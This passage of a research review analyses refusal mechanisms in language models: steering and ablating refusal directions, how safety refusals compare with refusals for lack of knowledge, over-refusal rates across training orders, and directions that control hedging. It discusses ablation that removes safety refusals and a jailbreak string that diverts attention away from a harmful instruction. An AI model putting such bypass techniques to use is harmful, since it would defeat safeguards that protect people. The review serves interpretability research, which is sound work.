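The overlap probably overstates how much the mechanisms have in common. Many of the sets used the same harmless prompts for comparison, and lists this long may include features that barely distinguish refusals from answers. The meaning of the shared features is also uncertain. Given examples from all the sets, a language model labelled one feature as being about harmful public messages, but given only requests beyond the studied model's abilities, it labelled the same feature as being about unsupported media. The researchers also took their measurements immediately before the answer, where similar wording alone could produce some of the overlap.

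### Refusing on instruction

A model can also refuse because it was told to. In their work on steering dimensionality, Wang and colleagues instructed models to refuse every request and gave them harmless questions, such as one about nuclear fission and fusion. The answers resembled safety refusals, although nothing in the questions called for caution.

Steering dimensionality is the smallest number of dimensions needed to control a behaviour reliably. To measure it, the researchers replaced the single direction with a subspace, the set of all combinations of k directions. Steering adds one of these combinations to the activations, and ablation removes the part of the activations that lies within the subspace. A behaviour has dimensionality t if each added dimension makes both interventions more effective up to t, but makes little difference after that.

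Wang and colleagues found that one dimension was enough to control safety refusal in both models they tested, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. This is consistent with the five-dimensional cones, because steering dimensionality measures how many directions a researcher needs, while a cone shows how many perpendicular directions are available. They also found that different directions could control safety refusal about equally well.

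By contrast, even five dimensions did not reliably control refusal on instruction. In Llama, steering improved little after three dimensions, and ablation failed in all four kinds of test. In Qwen, ablation changed refusals but also made many answers incoherent. Removing the subspace for safety refusal did little to stop either model from refusing on instruction.

Part of this contrast may come from how the researchers found the directions. For safety refusal, they compared harmful with harmless prompts. For instructed refusal, they compared finished refusals with finished answers to the same questions, which may have captured the wording of a refusal better than the decision to refuse. A good five-dimensional subspace for instructed refusal may still exist, even though they did not find one. But this would not explain why removing the safety subspace worked on safety refusals and largely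 failed on instructed ones. If every refusal depended on the decision that this subspace controls, removing it should have stopped both kinds.

Arditi and colleagues had seen an early sign of this. After they removed the refusal direction from Llama-2 7B, the model refused far more often with its standard system prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines, than without it. The written instructions may have supported refusal through a mechanism other than that direction, although further analysis suggested that the prompt's content did not fully explain the difference.

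### Harmful requests and questions about the model

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* split refusal in Gemma-2-9B-IT into two directions, one for harmful content and one for questions about the model itself, such as requests to reveal its instructions. The cosine between them was 0.25. The harmful-content direction had a cosine of 0.68 with the single refusal direction found by the method of Arditi and colleagues, while the direction for questions about the model had a cosine of 0.24. That single direction may therefore be a mixture in which harmful content has the larger share.

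The researchers then added the direction for harmful content while Gemma was answering questions about itself. It still refused more than 80% of the time, but its use of terms about danger and illegality rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Random directions of equal size gave at most 2.16. Asked for its safety guidelines, the steered model responded that it could not provide information that might be used to harm others. Adding the direction for questions about the model while Gemma was answering harmful requests changed the wording much less. These results support the finding by Joad and colleagues that directions can alter the stated reason for a refusal without removing the refusal.

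The study also provides tentative evidence of a shared late stage. Ablating features for harmful content in the middle of the model had little effect on questions about the model. Ablating them late in the model made Gemma somewhat more compliant with those questions too, by 0.65 points on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 1.35). The researchers favour two distinct circuits, partly because the two sets of features begin to matter at different depths. But two triggers can act at different depths and still lead to the same decision, and a common stage would produce the late effect on both behaviours, though that stage might only compose the refusal.

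The geometric comparison uses only ten prompts per category. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, shows that small samples can mislead. In one model, the cosine between safety refusal and political sensitivity was 0.83 with eight pairs of safety prompts but 0.06 with 120 pairs. Frank recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs for such comparisons. With the larger sample, the two directions were nearly perpendicular in four of the five models, so a topic that some models censor need not share a direction with danger. The forum post *Refusal Is Complicated As Hell* also reports two perpendicular refusal directions but does not treat them as proof of different causes.

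### How many directions can act on one control

A simple model shows why directions that differ so much can have the same effect. Suppose later layers compute a refusal score, w·h, where h is the activations and w is a direction that those layers read. The model refuses if the score exceeds a threshold. Steering by a along a unit direction r changes the score to

w·(h + a r) = w·h + a(w·r).

Steering along any direction r for which w·r is positive raises the score, and a large enough coefficient a takes it past the threshold. These directions need not be similar to one another. If w combines 11 perpendicular directions equally, each has a cosine of 1/√11, or about 0.30, with w and zero with the other ten. For a given a, steering along any of the 11 changes the score by the same amount.

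Ablation is more limited because it can remove only what the prompt has put there. Suppose a request to transcribe a recording moves the activations by s along a unit direction u. Let c be the cosine between u and the safety direction r, and suppose that u and r both have the same dot product k with w. The request contributes sk to the score. Ablating r reduces that to

w·(s u − s c r) = sk(1 − c).

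The directions for general harm and unsupported requests in Gemma had a cosine of 0.30, so ablation would leave 70% of the contribution. Itai and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.19 between knowledge refusal and safety refusal, which would leave 81%. Ablation would therefore remove only some of the refusals, because some requests would still exceed the threshold.

The threshold also determines whether a direction seems necessary. If two perpendicular directions each contribute 5 points to the score and the threshold is 8, removing either one stops the refusal, as with the cones. If the threshold is 4, removing either one changes nothing, as with most of the single-category directions in Gemma. In both cases, enough steering along either direction would produce a refusal. Both tests are therefore needed, because steering shows whether a direction can trigger refusal, while ablation shows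 whether the model depends on that direction for a particular prompt.

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) found direct evidence that different refusal directions affect a model's answers by the same route. They obtained refusal directions by three methods, and the cosine similarities between them were only 0.10 to 0.42. They then traced which connections between the model's components carried the effect of steering to the answer. In the three small models they studied, about a tenth of the connections were enough to recover 85% of the effect of a difference-in-means direction.

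In two of these models, Cheng and colleagues compared the sets of connections used by all three directions. The sets overlapped by roughly 90% or more, and each direction still worked when its effect was restricted to connections found for another. Random sets twice as large recovered less than 10% of the effect. This confirmed that directions with low cosine similarity can share a mechanism. However, all three directions were for safety refusal and entered the model at the same layer. The researchers did not test whether incomplete requests or questions about the model use the same connections.

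### Does strong steering only trigger a default?

Strong enough steering might make a model refuse regardless of what the direction represents. Models may learn to decline requests they can't interpret, and strong steering can make any request hard to interpret. The default refusal circuit that Lindsey and colleagues described would also produce refusals if steering disrupted the signals that normally switch it off. The 11 directions would then have similar effects because each moves the model away from ordinary, answerable requests, which were the comparison set for most of them.

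In the Gemma study, activating features for harmful content made the model refuse 8 of 50 harmless questions, and activating features for questions about the model made it refuse 7. Activating random features of matched size produced no refusals in 150 trials. But this is a weak control, because a random direction has little overlap with anything that later layers use. A stronger control would be to steer equally hard along a meaningful direction unrelated to refusal, such as the difference between cooking and history questions. If that also produced refusals, the agreement among the 11 directions would be much less informative.

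Steered refusals also seem to depend less than ordinary ones on attention, the process by which a model selects which earlier tokens to draw information from. When Cheng and colleagues held those selections at their unsteered values, steering lost only about 9% of its effect. The selections can matter a great deal in ordinary refusals. The jailbreak string that Arditi and colleagues studied drew attention away from the harmful instruction, and the refusal signal fell sharply. They studied only one string in one model, but the contrast suggests that steering bypasses much of the process by which a model recognises a reason to refuse.

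Under steering, the models give varied reasons for refusing, so they are not simply producing one stock reply. They may still be making a default decision to decline, with the steering direction supplying the explanation. Because that default would itself be a shared decision, this possibility weakens the claim that ordinary requests of all 11 kinds trigger a common control more than it weakens the idea that such a control exists. Ablation is a better test of the claim about ordinary requests because it does not force the model to refuse. It suggests that many of Gemma's non-safety refusals depend partly on the same activations as its safety refusals, while the instructed refusals in Llama and Qwen mostly do not.

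## Refusing from danger and refusing from ignorance compared inside the model

Language models refuse dangerous requests, such as how to pick a lock, and also questions outside their knowledge, such as who wrote an invented novel. If caution were one disposition, both kinds of refusal should depend on much the same activations. Three studies from 2026 computed a direction in the model's activations for each kind and measured the cosine similarity between the two. The cosines range from slightly below zero to almost 0.8, although two of the studies include the same Gemma model.

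### Three sets of prompts

Aaliyan, in *Two Refusals or One?*, found almost no overlap between the directions for refusing from danger and refusing from ignorance in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Aaliyan computed each direction as a difference in means over pairs of contrasting prompts. Across all layers, the two directions' cosine similarity averaged 0.049 and peaked at 0.183. Smaller checks on two other models, at the layer that ranked highest for safety refusal, gave −0.039 for Qwen3-8B and 0.123 for Gemma-2-9B.

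Itai and colleagues compared three causes of refusal in Qwen3-4B, adding ambiguous questions to danger and lack of knowledge. Every pair of prompts shared a template and differed only in the words that should make the model decline. For danger, they took harmful instructions, such as a request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock, and replaced the action and its object with something like drafting a weekly meal plan. For ambiguity, they removed a detail that identified the answer. "When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out?" has one answer, but without the year it could refer to more than one film. A second language model wrote the replacements and checked the finished pairs. With 64 pairs for each cause, the most effective directions had these cosines:

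| Causes compared | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge and danger | 0.190 |
| Ambiguity and lack of knowledge | 0.163 |
| Ambiguity and danger | 0.092 |

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, also matched the two kinds of refusal to each other and found a far larger overlap. They wrote prompts in sets of four that share a template. In one set, the knowledge prompt asks for the phone number of a character in a novel, and the safety prompt asks for the number of a named person in the user's apartment building. Each has a control that the model should answer, one asking for the Library of Congress's number and the other for the building management office's.

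The researchers began with 600 candidate pairs on 20 topics, from personal data to malware, and 213 sets of four prompts passed their filters. The last filter kept a set only if all six models refused the two refusal prompts and answered the two controls. The models were Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, each in its released form and in a version the researchers trained further on both kinds of refusal.

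Son and colleagues subtracted each control's activations from those of its refusal prompt and averaged the results into one direction for each kind of refusal. The cosine between the two directions peaked between a quarter and halfway through the layers, at 0.699 to 0.794 depending on the model, and stayed high in later layers. Two newer models had peaks of 0.781 and 0.721. A separate set of 125 matched examples gave a cosine of 0.756 in one of the newer models.

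### Interventions on one refusal and their effect on the other

Aaliyan also ablated each direction and checked whether this disrupted the other behaviour. In the strongest setting for the safety direction, Llama's safety refusals fell from 98% to 16%, while its knowledge refusals went from 82% to 88%, which was not a statistically significant change. Most of Llama's safety refusals therefore depended on a direction that its knowledge refusals did not need. This rules out the simplest kind of sharing, in which both kinds of refusal depend on that one direction.

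The two kinds of refusal could still share a decision later in the model. Even at the highest cosine Aaliyan measured, 0.183, ablating the safety direction removes only about 3% (0.183²) of a signal along the knowledge direction. A later step that uses both signals would therefore still receive nearly all of the knowledge signal.

In the reverse test, ablating the knowledge direction only weakly affected knowledge refusal, so the test could not show whether safety refusal persists without knowledge refusal. The result is therefore a single dissociation. One setting could still control both refusals if knowledge refusal were less sensitive to it, but that seems unlikely. Llama's knowledge refusals were less reliable to begin with, so one would expect them to fail first.

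Ablating the knowledge direction has a surprisingly weak effect, given that a probe on the same activations classified held-out knowledge prompts with 100% accuracy. The model may decline by default unless it recognises a name, as Lindsey and colleagues found in another model, but this is an inference. If so, ablation would remove a sign that the name is unfamiliar but would not supply recognition, so the model would still decline. Subtracting the direction with enough strength might supply it.

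Results from Itai and colleagues fit this explanation. When they subtracted the knowledge direction at a strength of 16, Qwen3-4B began to answer questions about things that do not exist. Asked for the date of an invented baseball team's last no-hitter, the original model replied that there was no such team, while the steered model answered June 15th, 2023.

They also found clear cross-effects. One test question asked who plays Susie Trenton in the film *When We First Met*, which has no such character. Before steering, the model's written reasoning included that it did not recall her, and it named nobody. After the researchers subtracted the safety direction at layer 19, the reasoning described Susie Trenton as one of the main characters, and the model answered that an invented actress, Emily Lacey, played her.

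The question is not dangerous, so steering along a direction that represented only danger should have made little difference to the model's response. The change also appeared in the reasoning, before the final answer, so steering had altered what the model treated as known as well as its willingness to reply.

Other combinations also made the model invent facts. Subtracting the ambiguity direction made it name a composer for the national anthem of Pineworth, a country that does not exist. Subtracting the knowledge direction made it invent an editor for the *Canberra Times*, when it had previously said it lacked current information. Across the test prompts, steering along either the knowledge or the safety direction changed all three kinds of refusal. Steering along the ambiguity direction changed knowledge refusals but not safety refusals.

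A likely explanation for this asymmetry is the size of the gap that the push has to cross. From the middle layers onward, harmful and harmless prompts lie further apart in Qwen3-4B than the prompts in the other two comparisons. The model also refused every harmful request before steering, so many of those refusals may have had a wide margin. The cosine cannot explain the asymmetry, because it is the same in both directions. At a cosine of 0.092, a push of 16 along either the ambiguity or the safety direction moves the activations by about 1.5 along the other.

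These cross-effects are compatible with the lack of one in Llama, because when the cosine between two directions is small, steering along one affects the other far more than ablating the first does. Testing whether the two models really differ would require applying both interventions to both models with the same prompts.

Son and colleagues tested behaviour only by adding directions while the models read the control prompts. Adding either direction made the models refuse both kinds of control prompt more often, with a strong effect in Llama, a moderate one in Qwen and a weak one in Gemma. This shows that either direction can trigger a refusal, but not that an ordinary knowledge refusal depends on the safety direction. The experiment in which Joad and colleagues added eleven directions to Gemma has the same limitation.

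### How small is a cosine of 0.19?

Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. To see why, compare a fixed direction with a random unit vector in d dimensions. The squares of the vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d. Since one can choose the axes so that the fixed direction is the first of them, the cosine is simply the first coordinate, and its typical size is

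1/√d.

In the 2,560 dimensions of Qwen3-4B, the cosine similarity between two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.0198. Itai and colleagues generated random directions and found the same spread, about 0.02 on either side of zero. Steering along these directions had no systematic effect on refusals.

By this standard, 0.190 is almost ten times the typical chance value and 0.092 is more than four times. Aaliyan's mean of 0.049 is about three times the chance value of 0.016 for Llama's 4,096 dimensions. All of these cosines are small, but none looks like the cosine of two random directions.

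But random directions are too lenient a baseline, because real activations vary much more along some dimensions than others. If the variation were spread evenly over just 28 dimensions, unrelated contrasts would typically have a cosine of 1/√28, or about 0.19. A better baseline would be the typical cosine between contrasts that have nothing to do with refusal.

Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, show how much overlap can come from such shared variation. They gave 11 models mathematics and coding questions that have no valid answer, such as the cotangent of −540 degrees, along with similar answerable questions. For each model, they compared the direction that separates impossible from answerable questions with the direction for safety refusal. The cosine between the two directions averaged 0.240 and reached 0.781 for coding questions in Gemma-3-4B.

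Du and Hu then identified the 100 dimensions along which the answerable questions varied most and removed them from the direction for impossible questions, which lowered the mean cosine to 0.087. On average, these dimensions accounted for about 81% of the original overlap, and they attribute that share to topic, format and sentence structure. In Llama-3.1-8B, where they had to use a stand-in for the safety direction, the cosine fell from about 0.25 to 0.07. The remaining overlap was still 2 to 13 times what random directions gave.

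This comparison concerns recognising a problem rather than refusing, because the models almost never declined the impossible questions outright. They either pointed out the error or answered anyway. Du and Hu therefore computed another direction from impossible questions where the model noticed the problem and ones where it did not. This direction had a cosine similarity of 0.40 with the direction for recognising impossibility, but only 0.08 with the direction for safety refusal. So a model can represent a good reason not to answer, and sometimes act on it, with little involvement of the safety direction.

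A small cosine can also lead to the opposite mistake, where one function is taken for two. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) estimated the direction for knowledge refusal in Qwen3-1.7B by three methods: a probe, a sparse autoencoder feature and direct optimisation. The three directions were 50 to 81 degrees apart (cosines of 0.64 to 0.16). Two estimates of a single kind of refusal can therefore be further apart than the directions Itai and colleagues found for two different kinds.

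Pushing the model's activations along any of Kazei's three directions replaced most invented answers with the opening words of a refusal. Only about a third of these openings continued into complete refusals, and forcing the model to begin with the same words, without changing its activations, led to complete refusals equally often. The shared effect of the three directions may therefore be control over the first few words.

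### Checking the common component

Son and colleagues split each of their two directions into a part common to both and a part specific to one kind of refusal. They reported that the common part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95, out of a total of 1, and concluded that most of each direction is shared. But these lengths follow directly from the cosines between the two directions, so they are not additional evidence of overlap.

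Call the two unit directions k and s, and their cosine c. Son and colleagues defined the common direction as the bisector, which lies halfway between them:

m = (k + s)/|k + s|.

The squared length of k + s is 2 + 2c. The part of k that lies along m therefore has length

k·m = (1 + c)/√(2 + 2c) = √((1 + c)/2),

and the part left over has length √((1 − c)/2). The same holds for s.

| Cosine c | Length along the bisector | Length left over |
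|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.190 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| 0.699 | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| 0.794 | 0.95 | 0.32 |

The last two rows use the lowest and highest peak cosines that Son and colleagues measured, and they match the reported lengths exactly. The decomposition restates the cosine, so it is not separate evidence of sharing. It also makes the overlap sound larger than it is, because even two perpendicular directions, which have nothing in common, would each have 0.71 of their length along the bisector.

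Their probes do provide separate evidence. A probe trained to distinguish all refusal prompts from all controls did very well, beating a version trained on shuffled labels by about 0.45 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe trained to distinguish knowledge refusals from safety refusals beat its shuffled version by only about 0.11. The first result is weak evidence of a common component, because a probe can add up two unrelated cues. The second is stronger evidence because it suggests that the activations for the two kinds of prompt are hard to separate.

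Son and colleagues also trained probes on one kind of refusal and tested them on the other. The two transfers differed sharply:

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy across the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Safety refusal | Knowledge refusal | 80% to 86% |
| Knowledge refusal | Safety refusal | 58% to 63% |

Guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues infer that safety refusal relies more on the shared component, while knowledge refusal depends more on a later assessment of whether the model can answer. Another explanation is that the invented names in the knowledge prompts are an especially reliable cue. A probe trained on those prompts would learn to rely on the names and then fail on safety prompts, which have no such cue. The accuracies within each kind of refusal fit this explanation, at 95% to 96% for knowledge and 82% to 86% for safety. A probe also learns a cut-off, and one that suits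 knowledge prompts could misclassify safety prompts even if the probe's direction suited both.

### Committing first and giving reasons later

In Son and colleagues' "commit-then-specify" account of refusal, the model first commits to refusing through the shared component, and later layers specify whether the reason is ignorance or danger. To trace the reason, they took the knowledge-specific part of the direction at the final layer and measured how far each kind of refusal extended along it at every layer. Both measurements stayed near zero through most of the model. In the last layers, knowledge refusals shifted positive and safety refusals shifted negative.

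Part of this pattern follows from the method, because the two leftover parts in the decomposition are exact opposites, so one value at the final layer must be positive and the other negative. The researchers repeated the analysis with reference directions from other layers and still found most of the separation late in the model, which makes the choice of layer a less likely explanation. But they measured the differences between prompts without normalizing their length, so the gap would also widen late in the model if those differences grew from layer to layer.

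They also identified the words that each final-layer direction makes more likely. The common direction raised the likelihood of "sorry" and "regret" relative to "yes" and "sure". The difference between the two directions separated words such as "presently" from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Steering along the parts specific to each direction changed the reasons the models gave for refusing.

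This is good evidence that late layers shape the stated reason, but weaker evidence that the grounds for refusing form there. A model must detect something wrong with a request before it can decline, and the probes transferred unequally from the early layers onward. The grounds may therefore differ from the start, with the late layers mainly turning them into words. It is also uncertain whether the model commits to refusing early, because the evidence for this is the high cosine in the early and middle layers, which depends on how closely the prompts isolate refusal.

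### The order of training

To prepare the further-trained versions of their models, Son and colleagues trained each model on knowledge refusal and safety refusal in both orders. The order made a large difference to over-refusal. The table shows the share of harmless prompts that each model refused on a standard test of over-refusal:

| Model | Before training | Knowledge, then safety | Safety, then knowledge |
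|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 26% | 15% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35% | 18% | 66% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 83% | 32% | 84% |

Training on safety before knowledge also made the models decline more factual questions. Llama declined 82% of the questions in one set when safety training came first, compared with 41% when it came second, and its general test scores also fell. Son and colleagues suggest that the safety objective broadly suppresses answering when knowledge training follows it.

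The safety data suggests a simpler explanation, because it also teaches models to answer harmless requests that look dangerous. Knowledge training alone raised Llama's refusals of harmless prompts from 26% to 60%, and safety training may reverse this increase, but only if it comes after knowledge training. This explanation is an inference, and it fits Gemma less well, since knowledge training alone lowered Gemma's refusals of harmless prompts from 83% to 69%. On either explanation, training aimed at one kind of refusal affected the other.

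The internal measurements changed much less. Probes trained on safety refusal transferred to knowledge refusal better than the reverse, whichever kind the model was trained on first. In the versions trained on knowledge first, the peak cosine fell from 0.794 to 0.745 in Llama and by less in the other two models. Over-refusal can therefore shift a lot while the angle between the two directions hardly changes, so the cosine is a poor predictor of how training on one kind of refusal will affect the other.

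### Why the overlaps differ

Differences between models cannot explain most of the disagreement. On the same model, the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, Aaliyan obtained 0.123 and Son and colleagues obtained 0.711. The Llama models they tested are also closely related.

The choice of layer explains at most part of the difference. Son and colleagues report the cosine from the layer where it is highest, which favours a large value, but even the highest cosine at any layer of Aaliyan's Llama was only 0.183. Itai and colleagues compared a knowledge direction from layer 19 with a safety direction from layer 17, which may have lowered their cosine somewhat, because a model can represent the same property differently at different layers. These two studies both took their activations from the last token before the answer, so token position does not explain the difference between them.

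The difference in filtering may matter more. Son and colleagues kept only prompts that every model refused, while Itai and colleagues kept pairs that a second model judged suitable, whether or not Qwen3-4B refused them. If Qwen3-4B answered some of the questions about invented things, the knowledge direction would partly reflect the presence of invented names rather than refusal.

A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that both kinds of refusal share a component, that their other parts are perpendicular, and that the cosine is 0.75 when the model always refuses. If the model refused only half of the knowledge questions, the shared component would be half as large in the average, and the cosine would fall to 0.57. It would fall to 0.19 only if the model refused just 13% of them. Filtering alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, unless Qwen3-4B declined very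 few of the questions about invented things.

The remaining explanation, and probably the main one, is how Itai and colleagues matched their prompts. They matched the two prompts within each pair, but not the knowledge pairs with the safety pairs. The knowledge direction comes from swapping names in factual questions, and the safety direction comes from swapping actions in instructions. If the two refusals share a component, these differences could partly hide it.

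Son and colleagues avoided this problem by using one template for all four prompts, but their controls may have introduced another. In the phone number example, both controls replace an individual with an institution. This may be common in the data, because the instructions for writing both kinds of control recommended public institutions. Both directions would then contain the difference between individuals and institutions, which is unrelated to refusal.

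Similar controls can produce a large cosine on their own. Suppose the two control groups had the same average activations, and this average and the averages for the two kinds of refusal prompt were all equally far apart. The three averages would form an equilateral triangle, and the two directions would be the sides that start from the controls. Those sides are 60 degrees apart, so their cosine would be 0.5 even if the refusals had no decision in common. The same geometry may have raised the cosines that Joad and colleagues found, since most of their prompt sets shared a pool of harmless prompts.

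The controls that Son and colleagues used were similar but not identical, so 0.5 is only a rough guide. In the released Llama, the average cosine between the activations of the two controls was 0.938, compared with 0.898 between the two refusal prompts. The researchers cite this as evidence that shared templates do not explain the overlap, but one would also expect this result if both controls tended to name the same kind of institution. The peak cosines they report are well above 0.5, so the two kinds of refusal prompt probably share something that the controls lack, which could be a decision to decline or just the mention of an individual.

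The topics could also have increased the overlap. The knowledge prompts use the same templates as the safety prompts, on subjects such as surveillance, fraud and malware. A model asked how to get into the account of an invented company might refuse because the request involves a break-in, not because it doesn't recognize the company. The filter checked that the models refused, but not why. If some knowledge refusals were really safety refusals, that would raise the cosine, help safety probes transfer to knowledge prompts, and make the two kinds of refusal hard to tell apart.

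The studies of knowledge refusal also use different kinds of unanswerable question. Itai and colleagues asked about invented things, while every refusal in Kazei's main experiment was to a question about events after the model's training data ended. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports that models represent whether a question can be answered separately from whether their own answer is right. An overlap measured with questions about invented things may therefore not hold for questions about real facts a model hasn't learned.

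New controls could settle much of the disagreement. Researchers could keep Son and colleagues' templates but replace the character in the novel with a real public figure whose office number is published, so that only the safety control swaps an individual for an institution. If the cosine stayed near 0.75, it would be best explained by a shared decision to decline, whereas a fall towards 0.2 would mean that most of the overlap had come from the controls. Researchers could then ablate each direction and count both kinds of refusal on the same prompts to see whether the models depend on what the directions share.

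## Internal uncertainty and the words that express it

A model that does not know an answer can refuse, guess and sound sure, guess and add "I think", or guess and report a confidence of, say, 40%. In the few models tested so far, hedging and refusing for lack of knowledge seem to share a mechanism. The evidence on whether reported confidence shares it too is much weaker, and no study appears to have compared the internal mechanisms of hedging and safety refusal.

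### Three measures of doubt

Besides counting contradictions among repeated answers, as Yona and colleagues did, researchers can estimate internal uncertainty with semantic entropy, which sorts the answers into groups by meaning. "Vienna" and "She was born in Vienna" go into one group because each implies the other. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

Suppose a researcher asks ten times where a painter was born, and the model answers Vienna seven times, Graz twice and Linz once. The entropy of these answers is 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. Low entropy is a sign of consistency rather than knowledge, because a model that repeats one wrong answer ten times also scores 0, as does one that refuses ten times.

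A researcher can ask a model for its confidence as a number, but hedges have to be converted into numbers. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) had people rate the confidence of hedged sentences from 0 to 100, then trained a small model to predict the ratings. People read hedges differently, and the researchers accept that "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably mean 30% or 70%.

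Once hedges are on a numerical scale, the same calibration test works for both. Expected calibration error groups answers by confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers at 60% confidence, of which 26 are right. Its calibration error is

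0.6 × |0.75 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.65 − 0.60| = 0.11.

This model is overconfident in the first group and slightly underconfident in the second. If it had given every answer 71% confidence, which is its overall accuracy, its calibration error would be zero, but users could not tell which answers to trust. A second measure, AUROC, shows how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The 100 answers in the example score only 0.56.

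Tao and colleagues compared hedges with confidence numbers on a set of difficult factual questions. The figures for hedges come from a prompt that told the models to hedge when unsure:

| Model | Calibration error: hedges | Calibration error: numbers | AUROC: hedges | AUROC: numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.49 |

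GPT-5's numerical confidence separated right answers from wrong ones far better than its hedges did, while the reverse was true of Claude Sonnet 4. Numbers and hedges are therefore not interchangeable measures of a single underlying estimate. But the AUROC figures treat a refusal as zero confidence, so part of Claude's 0.82 may come from declining questions it would have got wrong. The prompts for hedges and numbers also differed, which could explain some of the contrast.

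Without an instruction to hedge, GPT-5's wording was no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.50. Yona and colleagues had found a similar result in earlier Gemini and GPT models, which answered without hedging even when their answers varied between attempts. Asking those models to hedge helped only a little. They hedged some answers that they gave consistently and failed to hedge others that varied.

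### A direction for hedging

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, found a direction that controls hedging in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model factual questions with a prompt that encouraged it to express uncertainty, and a larger model scored how much doubt each answer conveyed. They computed the direction as the difference in mean activations between the questions that drew the most doubtful answers and those that drew the least doubtful ones. They took these activations at the last token of the question, so the direction reflects the model's state before it writes anything.

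Directions found with three question sets were closely aligned from the middle layers onward. Adding the direction made answers more doubtful and subtracting it made them more assertive, including on question sets not used to find it.

The doubt the models expressed followed their internal uncertainty only loosely. Before steering, its correlation with semantic entropy averaged 0.28 to 0.34 in the three small models and 0.60 in the larger Llama-3.1-70B. The lowest value was 0.05, for Llama-3.1-8B on PopQA, a set with many questions about obscure subjects. Refusals probably explain part of this. That model refused 43% of the questions. A refusal counts as strong doubt, but a question the model refuses every time has very low entropy.

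Ji and colleagues then used the direction to bring the model's expressed doubt closer to its semantic entropy. When a detector flagged an answer as a likely error, they steered the model towards hedging, and steered more strongly the more its semantic entropy exceeded its expressed doubt. Wrong answers that conveyed little doubt fell by about 30% on average across four models, while the share of correct answers dropped by at most about two percentage points.

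Some of these errors became hedged errors, while others disappeared because the model gave fewer wrong answers. One can separate the two using the error rates that the researchers report:

| Model | Confident errors before | Confident errors after | Points due to fewer wrong answers | Points due to hedging wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.4% | 22.3% | 6.7 | 3.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 46.9% | 29.1% | 11.5 | 6.3 |
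| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1% | 34.6% | 5.0 | 8.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 29.7% | 23.5% | 2.7 | 3.5 |

Since correct answers did not become more common, the wrong answers that disappeared must have become refusals. This shift accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral. Mistral's refusal rate rose from 7.8% to 21.2%. An intervention aimed at hedging therefore also had a large effect on knowledge refusal.

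However, the direction may have included refusal as well as hedging from the start. Ji and colleagues selected the answers that conveyed the most doubt, and "I don't know" conveys more doubt than "I think it was Vienna". They also note that the models' ordinary answers rarely hedged without refusing. The prompt that encouraged uncertainty may have produced more hedges without refusal, but the direction probably still mixes hedging and refusal to some extent.

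Part of the effect was also unrelated to hedging. In Llama-3.1-8B, pushing the flagged answers in a random direction cut confident errors by 4.4 points on average, compared with 10.1 for the hedging direction.

### One set of features for "might" and "I don't know"

Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, separated hedging from refusal by fixing the form of the answer in advance. They gave Qwen3-4B 450 short puzzles. In one, a pencil is in the red, white or blue box, but not the white one. When asked whether the pencil is in the blue box, the model should answer that it might be. A matching puzzle also rules out the red box, so the pencil must be in the blue one.

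The model answered in words, with the option of "I don't know", or by rating its confidence from 1 to 5, where any rating below 5 counted as uncertain. When the clues left the answer open, it still expressed certainty 14% of the time in words, 27% when it could answer "I don't know", and 80% in its ratings.

To find the cause, the researchers used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce what part of a layer computes. They looked for features that were more active when the answer was open and that also pushed the model towards "might" or "could" instead of "is" or "did". They then tripled the activity of the 20 strongest features on puzzles that the model had got wrong through overconfidence:

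| Form of answer | Overconfident errors corrected |
|---|---|
| Words such as "is" and "might" | 32 of 34 |
| "I don't know" | 30 of 82 |
| Confidence from 1 to 5 | 1 of 241 |

The researchers chose these features for their effect on "might" and "could", so the new "I don't know" answers cannot come from refusals mixed into the selection. This is the best evidence so far that hedging and knowledge refusal share a mechanism, although it comes from one small model with its written reasoning switched off. The "I don't know" answers also differ from most other knowledge refusals, because the missing fact was absent from the puzzle rather than from the model's memory.

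The failure with confidence ratings is harder to interpret. On the errors, the model gave the rating 5 an average probability of 95%, and boosting the features lowered the expected rating slightly, but almost never enough to change the rating the model gave. The features may therefore affect ratings too, but too weakly to show. The question was also ambiguous, because a model that has worked out that the clues don't determine an answer could rate its confidence in that conclusion as 5.

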